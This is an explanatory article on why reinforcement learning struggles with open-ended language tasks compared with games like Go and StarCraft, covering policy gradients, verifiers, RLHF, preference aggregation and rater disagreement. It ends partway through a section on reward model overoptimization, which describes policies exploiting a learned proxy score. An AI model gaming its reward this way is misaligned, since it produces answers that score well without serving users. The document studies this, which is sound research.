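# Why open-ended language tasks are harder for reinforcement learning than games

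## What reinforcement learning is, in games and in language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a numerical score for the result, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. During the 2010s, RL produced programs that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, beat the strongest human Go players, and reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. The Go program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, when specialists had thought play at that level was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*).

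Since 2022 AI companies have applied the same family of methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. RL has improved these models substantially on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. Advice, fiction and most conversation can't be checked this way, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists the design of rewards for open-ended tasks among the unsolved problems. Researchers disagree about what makes these tasks hard. Some point to the number of things a model could write, and others to the lack of a score or of a realistic place to practise. Some think that a model that has already learned language faces no special obstacle.

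### One Atari game, part by part

In Seaquest, an Atari 2600 game, the player steers a submarine, shoots at enemies, picks up swimmers and has to surface before the air runs out. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned this and several dozen other Atari games into standard RL problems by wrapping a software copy of the console in a common interface. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus one button, so the *action space*, the set of possible actions, contains 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. The *reward* at each step is usually the change in the game's score since the last frame. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the moment the software resets the game until the game is over. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with through the joystick, including the submarine, the enemies and the scoring. It responds to the agent's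 actions and supplies the reward.

The *state* is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. A single screen from an Atari game is not enough, because it doesn't show which way things are moving. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) therefore defines the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far. In practice, its neural network received only the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

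A *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in the current state. Mnih and colleagues' network estimated how much reward would follow each joystick action. Their policy was to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action otherwise, so that the agent kept trying different actions. They used the same network design and training settings for seven games. Their method beat all earlier ones on six of the games and a human expert on three.

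The network received the pixels, the list of actions, the score and a signal that the game had ended, but no explanation of what a submarine was. These inputs were enough because the console computed the score automatically on every frame, for as many games as the researchers wanted to run. Bellemare and colleagues' software could run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of real play, and could save a position and return to it later.

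### What the agent maximises, and how

The agent's objective is the *expected return*, the total reward it collects over an episode, averaged over all the ways the episode might go. Many game systems also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. Leaving the discount out, and writing $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the network (its parameters), the objective is

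$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\right].$$

The most direct way to raise $J$ is the *policy gradient*. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy $\pi_\theta$, and the algorithm then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action the agent took there, and $G_t$ the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, reads the formula as a product of two things. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which to change the parameters so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely. The number in front scores how well things went. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it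 less likely.

For example, suppose a policy has two actions, with one adjustable number behind each, and gives "up" a probability of 0.2 and "down" 0.8. If it plays up and receives a reward of 1, one update with a step size of 0.5 raises the probability of up to about 0.36. A reward of −1 would instead cut it to about 0.10. A reward of 0 would change nothing, so an agent that never receives a nonzero reward never learns, however long it plays.

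The method is also crude, because if the only reward comes at the end of a won game, it reinforces every move in that game equally, including the blunders. It takes a great many games for good moves to be reinforced more than bad ones. Working out which actions caused a result is the problem of *credit assignment*. Most implementations reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected return, so that an action is reinforced only when the result is better than expected. PPO and GRPO, the most common algorithms in language-model training, refine this method.

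The same formula applies to video games, board games and language, because it requires only a policy whose action probabilities can be computed and a numerical reward at the end.

### Four settings side by side

Go is in some ways the simplest of the games. A player either places a stone on one of the board's 361 points or passes. Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), who built AlphaGo, estimated that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and that a game lasts about 150 moves. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described its successor, AlphaZero, which learned by *self-play*. The program started from random moves and learned only from games against itself, each of which the rules scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. The researchers noted that Go's simple action space and two-valued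 outcome may both help a neural network to learn.

StarCraft II is much more complicated. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each can see only the parts of the map where they have units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described AlphaStar, a program whose every action specified what to do (out of several hundred types of command), which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Together these options give approximately 10<sup>26</sup> choices at each step, and a game of about ten minutes involves thousands of actions. The much smaller figure of 10<sup>8</sup> that is sometimes quoted comes from *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) and refers to an earlier point-and-click interface. The number of possible actions depends partly on how engineers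 define an action, in language as well as in games.

A language model writes a chat reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model usually chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An answer of two or three paragraphs is a few hundred tokens long.

| | Atari | Go | StarCraft II | One chat reply |
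|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions at each step | up to 18 joystick actions | 361 points or a pass; about 250 legal moves in a typical position | about 10<sup>26</sup> | one token out of 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Steps in an episode | up to 3,600 in Bellemare and colleagues' tests | about 150 | thousands | hundreds |
| What the agent can observe | the screen | the whole board | part of the map | the text so far |
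| What an action leads to | the console's next frame | a new position, then the opponent's move | whatever the game engine and the opponent do | the same text, one token longer |
| Reward | running score | win or loss at the end | win, tie or loss at the end | none built in |

StarCraft offers about 10<sup>26</sup> choices per step, some twenty powers of ten more than the largest language-model vocabulary in the table. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which compares that figure with Atari's 18, says it is almost impossible for any collection of recorded games to cover such a space well. AlphaStar still reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Of the four settings in the table, only language comes without a rule that turns the end of an episode into a number, as the last row shows.

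Of the three game systems, only AlphaStar used a method close to the policy gradient formula above. The Atari network learned to estimate returns, and AlphaZero trained its policy to imitate the results of its own look-ahead search.

### A language model is already a policy

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This makes the model a policy, with the text as the state and the next token as the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that engineers therefore need no separate policy network and can train the language model itself.

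Suppose a user writes that a friend's mother has died and asks for help with a letter. The first state is that request. The model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible first tokens and draws one, perhaps "Dear". The next state is the request plus "Dear". *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the standard formal version of this process. The reward is zero at every token except the last, a special marker that ends the reply. The reward at that token is the score for the whole reply.

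The next state is the old text with a token added, so the action determines it completely. As Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness lies in the policy. A software Atari console can be just as predictable, but in Go and StarCraft the next state also depends on an opponent. The language model also determines how long the episode lasts. The predictable next state and the model's control over length hold only within a single reply. Once the user answers, the state includes text the model didn't write, and appending tokens no longer describes how the environment behaves.

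The choice of the token as the unit of action is a convention. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out the alternatives: with a token as the action, the action space is as large as the vocabulary, while with a step of reasoning or the entire response as the action it becomes infinite. *From r to Q* (2024) uses the token view and the whole-reply view side by side, and Lambert notes that many implementations treat the complete reply as one action. For the basic policy gradient the choice makes no difference. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

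$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. Multiplying the left side by one final reward gives the same update as multiplying every term on the right by it. The same training run can therefore have a hundred thousand actions or infinitely many, depending on who does the counting.

RL starts with a policy that can already predict text. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of existing text by raising $\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$. This is closely related to the policy gradient, except that pretraining makes all the tokens people wrote more likely, with equal weight, while RL uses tokens the model wrote and weights them by reward. Developers usually also train the model on example requests with good answers,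 so that it responds to instructions instead of continuing them.

A policy's *prior* is what it favours before RL begins. AlphaZero, which taught itself Go from scratch, had almost no prior. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. During RL, it then received a penalty whenever its action probabilities drifted from those of the imitating version. Language-model training commonly includes the same kind of penalty, called the *KL penalty*, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of itself. In this respect, language-model training is more like AlphaStar's training than AlphaZero's.

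### Where the reward comes from

With the state, the action and the policy in place, the reward is still missing, and developers supply it in two main ways.

One source of reward is a *verifier*, a program or fixed rule that decides whether an answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Yang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making it popular. Verifiers share much of what made games convenient. They take little compute to run, give the same result every time, and can mark as many attempts as the developer can generate.

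A *reward model* is a second neural network that scores answers in place of people. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and developers train the network to predict those choices. It can then score any new answer, and RL trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used at scale in 2022 for InstructGPT. More recently, developers have also used a language model to grade answers directly, often against a written list of criteria called a *rubric*.

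The update rule works the same way whether the reward comes from a verifier or a reward model, but the two rewards measure different things. A verifier checks whether a sum is correct, which is what the developer cares about, while a reward model predicts what some group of people would have preferred. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this mismatch to the history of the tools. The optimisation methods were developed for control problems, such as using as little energy as possible, where success is clearly defined and the same action in the same state earns the same reward. Human preferences drift over time, and notions of value in language can be fundamentally vague, but the paper observes that the methods have stayed much the same.

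### Language tasks and open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks are hard for reinforcement learning because their answers are hard to check, not simply because they involve language. An algebra problem and its solution are also written in words, yet a short program can tell whether the answer is 42. The same model can write a letter to a bereaved friend with the same vocabulary and perhaps the same number of tokens, but no program can tell whether the letter is right. A hundred quite different letters would do, and a fluent, grammatical, well-meant one might still hurt the friend.

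An *open-ended task* is one with many acceptable answers and no complete rule for telling good ones from bad. Much of what people ask for falls between the two examples. Tests can show that code works but not that a colleague will be able to read it, and a summary can be free of errors but omit the one thing the reader needed. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the reward functions in their survey are for tasks where a program can verify the answer or that reduce to choosing the better of two answers. They also note that even human annotators disagree substantially about creative work.

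Four differences between the games and such tasks could each account for the difficulty: the number of actions, ambiguity, depth and breadth.

"The number of actions" can mean the number of choices at a single step or the number of possible action sequences, and the two are easily confused. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, even when each step offers few choices. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking one second ahead in an Atari game, with 18 actions on each of 60 frames, would require simulating about 10<sup>75</sup> steps.

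A request can be ambiguous, as can the verdict on the response. The person who wants help with the letter has not said how close the friendship is, and may not know what tone they want until they see a draft. A clarifying question may uncover what a user wants, or it may prompt them to decide for the first time. StarCraft also hides information, but the enemy's army has a definite location, which the game engine records and a scout can find.

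Depth is the length of a chain of dependent steps. If each of 50 steps in an argument has a 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument is sound only about 8% of the time. Yang and colleagues show that the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain, so rewards become rare where the agent most needs them. Games can also be deep, and AlphaStar's matches ran to thousands of actions. But a StarCraft match ends in minutes with a winner, while the effect of a piece of advice may take weeks to appear, and the developer will probably never learn of it.

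Breadth is the range of tasks that one policy has to perform. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each, and AlphaStar had a separate main agent for each of StarCraft's three races. A chatbot has to handle the algebra problem, the letter, a tax question and a request for a limerick with a single set of parameters. The criteria for a good answer differ between these tasks, and often conflict within one answer, as when it should be both brief and complete. According to Yang and colleagues, developers mostly handle such conflicts by adding the competing goals together with fixed weights.

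## The view that the number of possible actions is the obstacle

In pretraining, the text supplies the right token, whereas an RL agent finds out what an action is worth only by trying it. The model therefore learns from each RL update only about the token it chose, while tens of thousands of others remain untested. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) argued from this contrast that a large action space makes RL inefficient. Several groups reached similar diagnoses between 2019 and 2022, working with models far smaller than today's.

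Experiments with video games partly support this view. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) compared agents trained with and without the actions they didn't need. In a StarCraft II practice scenario about building soldiers, blocking commands unavailable at that moment was crucial for learning. In two of the other three scenarios, it made no difference. Cutting Atari's 18 joystick actions to the four to nine that a game uses had no clear effect overall.

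### Text adventures

In a text adventure such as *Zork*, the player reads a description of a place and types a command, such as "go west". The game then displays more text and keeps a score. Text adventures are a useful test of this view because the actions are made of words but the reward is as clear as in Atari games.

*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2020) calculates that an agent writing four-word commands from a modest vocabulary of 700 words has 700<sup>4</sup>, or about 240 billion, to choose from. Perhaps ten are valid at any moment, meaning that the game can parse them and they change something in its world. An agent typing words at random would need about 24 billion attempts to find one.

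The researchers shrank the problem in two stages. They first extracted about 200 sentence patterns from each game's code, such as "put ___ in ___". Each pattern has at most two blanks, and filling them with words from the vocabulary still leaves about 98 million commands, too many to try. They then wrote a program to list the valid ones. It saves the game, fills a pattern with objects that are present, runs the command and checks whether the game's internal record of objects has changed. If so, it adds the command to the list. It then restores the saved game and tries the next command.

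One agent chose its commands from this list. A second composed its own from the patterns, although it also used the lists as a training aid. The first earned about 10% of the available points, based on the scores listed for each game (the 1.7% in the paper's text appears to be a misprint), and the second earned about 6%. In *Zork I*, the first earned 9% and the second 3%.

Choosing from a short list was therefore easier than composing a command, as we would expect if the number of possible actions were the obstacle. But the first agent had only a handful of options at each step and still missed nine tenths of the points. Another difficulty, according to Hausknecht's team, is that an agent without common sense has no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it.

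Language models have since made the lists unnecessary. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own commands in 25 of these games. GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, got 37.8% of the way through on average, and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. These figures measure progress through the story, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores. The failures that Phan and colleagues described mostly involved memory. Models acted as if they had picked up objects that they hadn't, or could not retrace their steps down a cliff.

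### Machine translation

Translation was an early testing ground for RL on language because translations are easy to score automatically. The BLEU score measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation. Researchers first trained a model on existing translations and then used RL to raise its BLEU score. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues used this method to set a record for Chinese-to-English translation, though they warned that the training was unstable.

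In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted that the reward accounted for much of the improvement from reinforcement learning. They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens the model initially ranked highest, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the model's first choice only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. In real translations, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

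The model draws its attempts from its own probabilities, so it mostly tries what it already favours, and even a mediocre reward then strengthens those favourites. Choshen and colleagues tested this on a full translation system by giving every output a reward of 1. Normal RL raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and the constant reward raised it to 30.72. Both runs made the model more confident in its existing preferences, and that alone seems to have improved the score.

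The vocabulary was the same size in every simulation, but the best token's starting rank varied, and RL worked when that rank was high enough. This result therefore doesn't show that large vocabularies are the obstacle, although it is often taken as evidence that they are.

Yehudai and colleagues cut the target vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000 and trained models to translate four languages into English. RL then added 1.2 BLEU points on average, compared with 0.3 with the full vocabulary. This is the most direct evidence for the view that the number of actions is the obstacle. However, the small-vocabulary models started from lower scores, so they had more room to improve, and they still scored lower after RL. On German-to-English translation, for example, they reached 23.23, compared with 25.67 for the full-vocabulary models. A smaller vocabulary also breaks words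 into more pieces, so each sentence takes more steps. The experiment therefore reduced the choices at each step without much reducing the number of sentences the model could write.

They also improved learning without removing any tokens. In a toy problem, they gave the agent many identical copies of each action. It learned faster when its network started out treating the copies alike, even though this gave it no information about which actions were rewarded. In translation, they applied the same idea by initializing the model's output layer with representations that place words with similar uses close together. This improved RL performance by 1.5 BLEU points on average. A large number of actions is less of an obstacle when trying one action also teaches the agent about others.

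### Masking the unlikely tokens

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected that the size of the action space, 32,000 to 50,000 tokens in the models they had in mind, was a core cause of unstable training. Their algorithm, NLPO, adds a mask to PPO. A periodically updated copy of the policy ranks the possible next tokens, and the mask keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, so the agent never tries them.

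NLPO generally did better than PPO across seven language tasks, but the margin could be small. In one task, the model had to continue a film review as positively as possible, and a classifier scored the result from 0 to 1. NLPO scored 0.611 and PPO 0.602. Stricter masks lowered NLPO's score, to 0.588 when only the top 50% was kept. Removing the KL penalty had a far larger effect, raising PPO's score to 0.838 but making the text less natural. PPO could evidently find high-scoring text without much difficulty, even with the whole vocabulary available.

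The mask also depends on what the model has already learned. Ramamurthy and colleagues warned that if the starting policy has learned nothing useful for the task, the mask removes the wrong tokens. They attributed NLPO's advantage mainly to the mask acting as an extra constraint that reflects what the policy has recently learned.

Masks have since returned for a different reason. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another, built for precision. The two programs round numbers differently, so they disagree slightly about each token's probability. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the possible error is largest for unlikely tokens and can build up over a long answer until training collapses. The paper's mask removes only tokens that are less than about two millionths as likely as the model's first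 choice. It corrects for the mismatch between the programs, and that problem would disappear if they agreed, however large the vocabulary.

### The chance of ever seeing a success

The best argument for the action-count view doesn't depend on any of these older systems. Suppose that an answer earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$. All $G$ attempts in a batch fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of at least one success is

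$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

For a batch of 16, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |

A batch with no success teaches the model nothing about how to succeed. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI (2025) used in *DeepSeek-R1*, makes this easy to see. It scores each answer against the others in its batch:

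$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If all 16 rewards are 0, every answer equals the average and the algorithm has no reason to prefer any of them.

More compute doesn't solve the problem when $p$ is tiny. To train its reasoning model R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the whole run would have produced about five successes.

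The number of actions enters this argument through $p$. For an agent that writes at random, $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are acceptable, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. But developers don't start RL with a language model that writes at random. Before RL, the model behind R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On a question that the model has this chance of solving, 93% of batches contain at least one correct answer. The arithmetic shows that RL needs a reasonable $p$ to begin with, but not that a large vocabulary makes $p$ small.

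### Tree search, from AlphaGo to language

An agent that rarely succeeds by direct attempts could instead search for a success. AlphaGo did this with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method of looking ahead that concentrates on the most promising moves. The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves, and it repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the root, it follows moves that have gone well so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
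2. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it adds the moves available there.
3. It estimates who is winning in the new position, mainly with a *value model*, a neural network that has learned from finished games.
4. It passes this estimate back up the path and updates the average for every move along it.

After many repetitions, the program plays the move it has explored most. AlphaZero's policy learned to imitate the search, so better search produced a better policy, which improved the next search.

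The DeepSeek researchers tried to reproduce this cycle with language. They had the model divide its reasoning into marked steps, used a value model to guide a search through them, and trained both models on the answers the search found. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for abandoning the attempt. Generating tokens involves an exponentially larger search space than chess, and when the researchers limited how far each branch could extend, the search got stuck on answers that were only locally good. The value model was also hard to train, and a poor one misdirects every step of the search.

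Only the first reason concerns the number of actions. Go also has far too many continuations to examine, but AlphaGo's value model let it ignore the unpromising ones. The DeepSeek researchers attributed AlphaGo's success to a value model that kept improving. Judging whether a half-finished proof is going well is much harder than judging a half-finished game of Go. The researchers added that their failure didn't rule out the method, and that search could still help a trained model answer questions.

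*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) later made tree search work during training, on mathematics problems with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. Each branch of the tree is a passage of up to 256 tokens. The model proposes eight passages at a time, and the tree can grow to a depth of 64. A verifier checks each finished answer, and the program passes the result back to the passages that led to it, without a learned value model. If every answer is wrong, the program trains the model against the one it was most confident about.

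The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95% using 330 GPU hours. Continuing with ordinary RL took 1,883 GPU hours to reach 62.02%. The gain is modest and depended on the details of the method, since the first, plain version of tree search lowered accuracy to 60.27%. But by the fifth round of training, the search had found a correct solution to a third of the hard problems that remained in the training set.

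A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>1203</sup> different passages of 256 tokens, and the search evaluates eight of them. This works because the model generates passages worth considering and a verifier can identify a correct answer if the model generates one.

### As many texts as games of Go

A simple count seems to refute the action-count view altogether. With about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, the number of possible games of Go is roughly

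$$250^{150}\approx 10^{360}.$$

A text of 77 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10<sup>362</sup> possibilities, which on this scale is close to the number for Go, a game that RL mastered from random play. Most chat replies are longer, but StarCraft II also has far more possibilities than Go. A thousand actions with 10<sup>26</sup> choices each give 10<sup>26,000</sup> sequences, and a text would need about 5,500 tokens to match that. AlphaStar still reached the top league in StarCraft II, although it had human games to start from.

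Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that every legal game of Go ends in a result, so even the first game between two copies of a random player contains moves to reinforce and moves to discourage. Random strings of tokens, however, are nearly all gibberish and receive the same reward of zero. Choshen and colleagues made the same point about translation, where "almost all possible sentences" are wrong and receive no reward.

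The reply succeeds, but it moves the difficulty from the number of possible texts to the tiny share of them that earn a reward. That share depends on the task and on who is writing. A mathematics problem may have one correct answer, while the letter to a bereaved friend could take many forms, so a model that already writes fluently should produce an acceptable letter more often than a correct solution to a hard problem. Yet RL has made more progress on mathematics, where a program can check which attempts succeeded, so the chance of success can't be the whole difficulty.

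## The view that the missing score is the obstacle

Another view is that open-ended language tasks are harder than games because they have no built-in score. Reinforcement learning can only increase the reward it is given, so developers have to build a reward from people's opinions.

### One request with three good answers

Suppose a user pastes in a short email, "Sam, the figures you sent are wrong. Send new ones by Thursday," and asks a chatbot to make it friendlier. Any of these replies would be reasonable:

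- Brief: "Hi Sam, thanks for these. A few of the figures look off. Could you send new ones by Thursday?"
- Warm: "Hi Sam, I hope you had a good weekend! Thank you so much for putting this together. I think a few figures may have slipped, so could you take another look when you get a chance, ideally by Thursday?"
- Helpful: "Hi Sam, some of the figures don't match mine. Could you send new ones by Thursday? I'm free tomorrow if you'd like to go through them together."

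The warm version is the friendliest, but Sam may not notice the deadline. The helpful version offers a meeting that the user never mentioned, and the brief one might still seem curt. The user didn't say how much clarity they would give up for warmth, and two people who typed the same words could want different replies.

The problem goes beyond tone. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to build small web applications from a written request. They note that the criteria for such work are often ambiguous, cover several dimensions and are only implicit in the request. A Go player also has to trade one advantage against another, such as territory now against influence later, but the result of the game shows whether the trade worked.

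### Building a score from comparisons

Most people would struggle to rate an email's friendliness on a numerical scale, but they can easily say which of two emails they prefer. In RLHF, the reward model turns such choices into a score. It usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a reward $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

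$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Equal rewards mean an even split. A gap of 1 means that 73% of choices favour A, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

The reward model computes $r$ from the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$. Training adjusts it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by lowering

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

for each pair, where $y_w$ is the reply the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They asked about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs.

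RL then trains the language model to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the policy that would be optimal if training worked perfectly:

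$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in reward matters.

### What happens when people disagree

Suppose that 60% of raters' choices favour the warm email over the brief one. The formula then gives a reward gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41.$$

A 60% preference for the warm version could come from a group in which everyone mildly favours it and picks it six times out of ten, or from one in which 60% of people always want it and 40% always want the brief version. The reward model receives the same data in both cases and learns the same gap between the two versions' scores.

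If the starting model writes the two versions equally often, the optimal policy writes the warm one 60% of the time when $\lambda$ is 1 and 98% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The higher rate does little harm in the first group, but in the second, 40% of people almost always get the version they didn't want.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US award for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most customers but badly hurts the students who need the money.

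With three replies, the pooled score can even go against the majority. Suppose that 60% of people rank the emails warm, brief, helpful, and the other 40% rank them brief, helpful, warm. If raters compare every pair equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives:

| Reply | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted reward (warm set to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 60% | 0 |
| Brief | 70% | 0.31 |
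| Helpful | 20% | −1.24 |

The brief email now scores higher than the warm one, although 60% of people still prefer the warm one. The brief email's score rose because everyone prefers it to the helpful email, which nobody ranked first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this method always ranks replies by their average share of wins, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic objection is that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. They add that many developers first reduce the choices on each pair to a majority vote. In this example, that would put the warm email back on top. The same opinions can therefore produce different scores, depending on the voting rule built into the training procedure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can dilute what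 a large group strongly wants and can also smooth away a minority's rare but important preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of values for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model identified replies where the two goals conflicted, even though its training data didn't show which goal each rater had judged. Such a model can help developers find disagreements, but they still have to decide whose preference should count.

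### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%. The researchers had screened these contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A second group, whom they hadn't screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, reports average agreement of 67.0% across 11 kinds of task, with a range of 59.5% to 74.3%.

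People seem to agree more about whether an answer is acceptable than about which of two answers is better. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of raters agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement on which of two answers was better was 72%, counting half an agreement when only one rater called it a tie. The sample was small (119 examples).

Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. If a share $q$ of raters prefers one of two replies, two raters picked at random agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 72.6% could arise in different ways:

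- If every comparison divided raters equally, $q$ would be about 84%. A perfect reward model would then predict 84% of individual choices.
- If raters were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, a perfect reward model would predict only about 73%.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of other contractors' choices. The first figure could be close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it. The training data don't show which, because most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor to save money. For the same reason, developers often can't tell a careless rating from a real difference of opinion.

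Raters can also agree and be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters may reward a confident answer even when it is false. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, told their contractors to reward humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the outcome was hard to predict.

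### Optimising a learned score too far

A reward model may judge typical replies fairly well and unusual ones badly. RL makes this worse because it moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including replies unlike any that people have rated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the size of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. The researchers had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They optimised language models against the proxies and used the gold model to measure how good the replies really were.

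They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary RL. The other, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$
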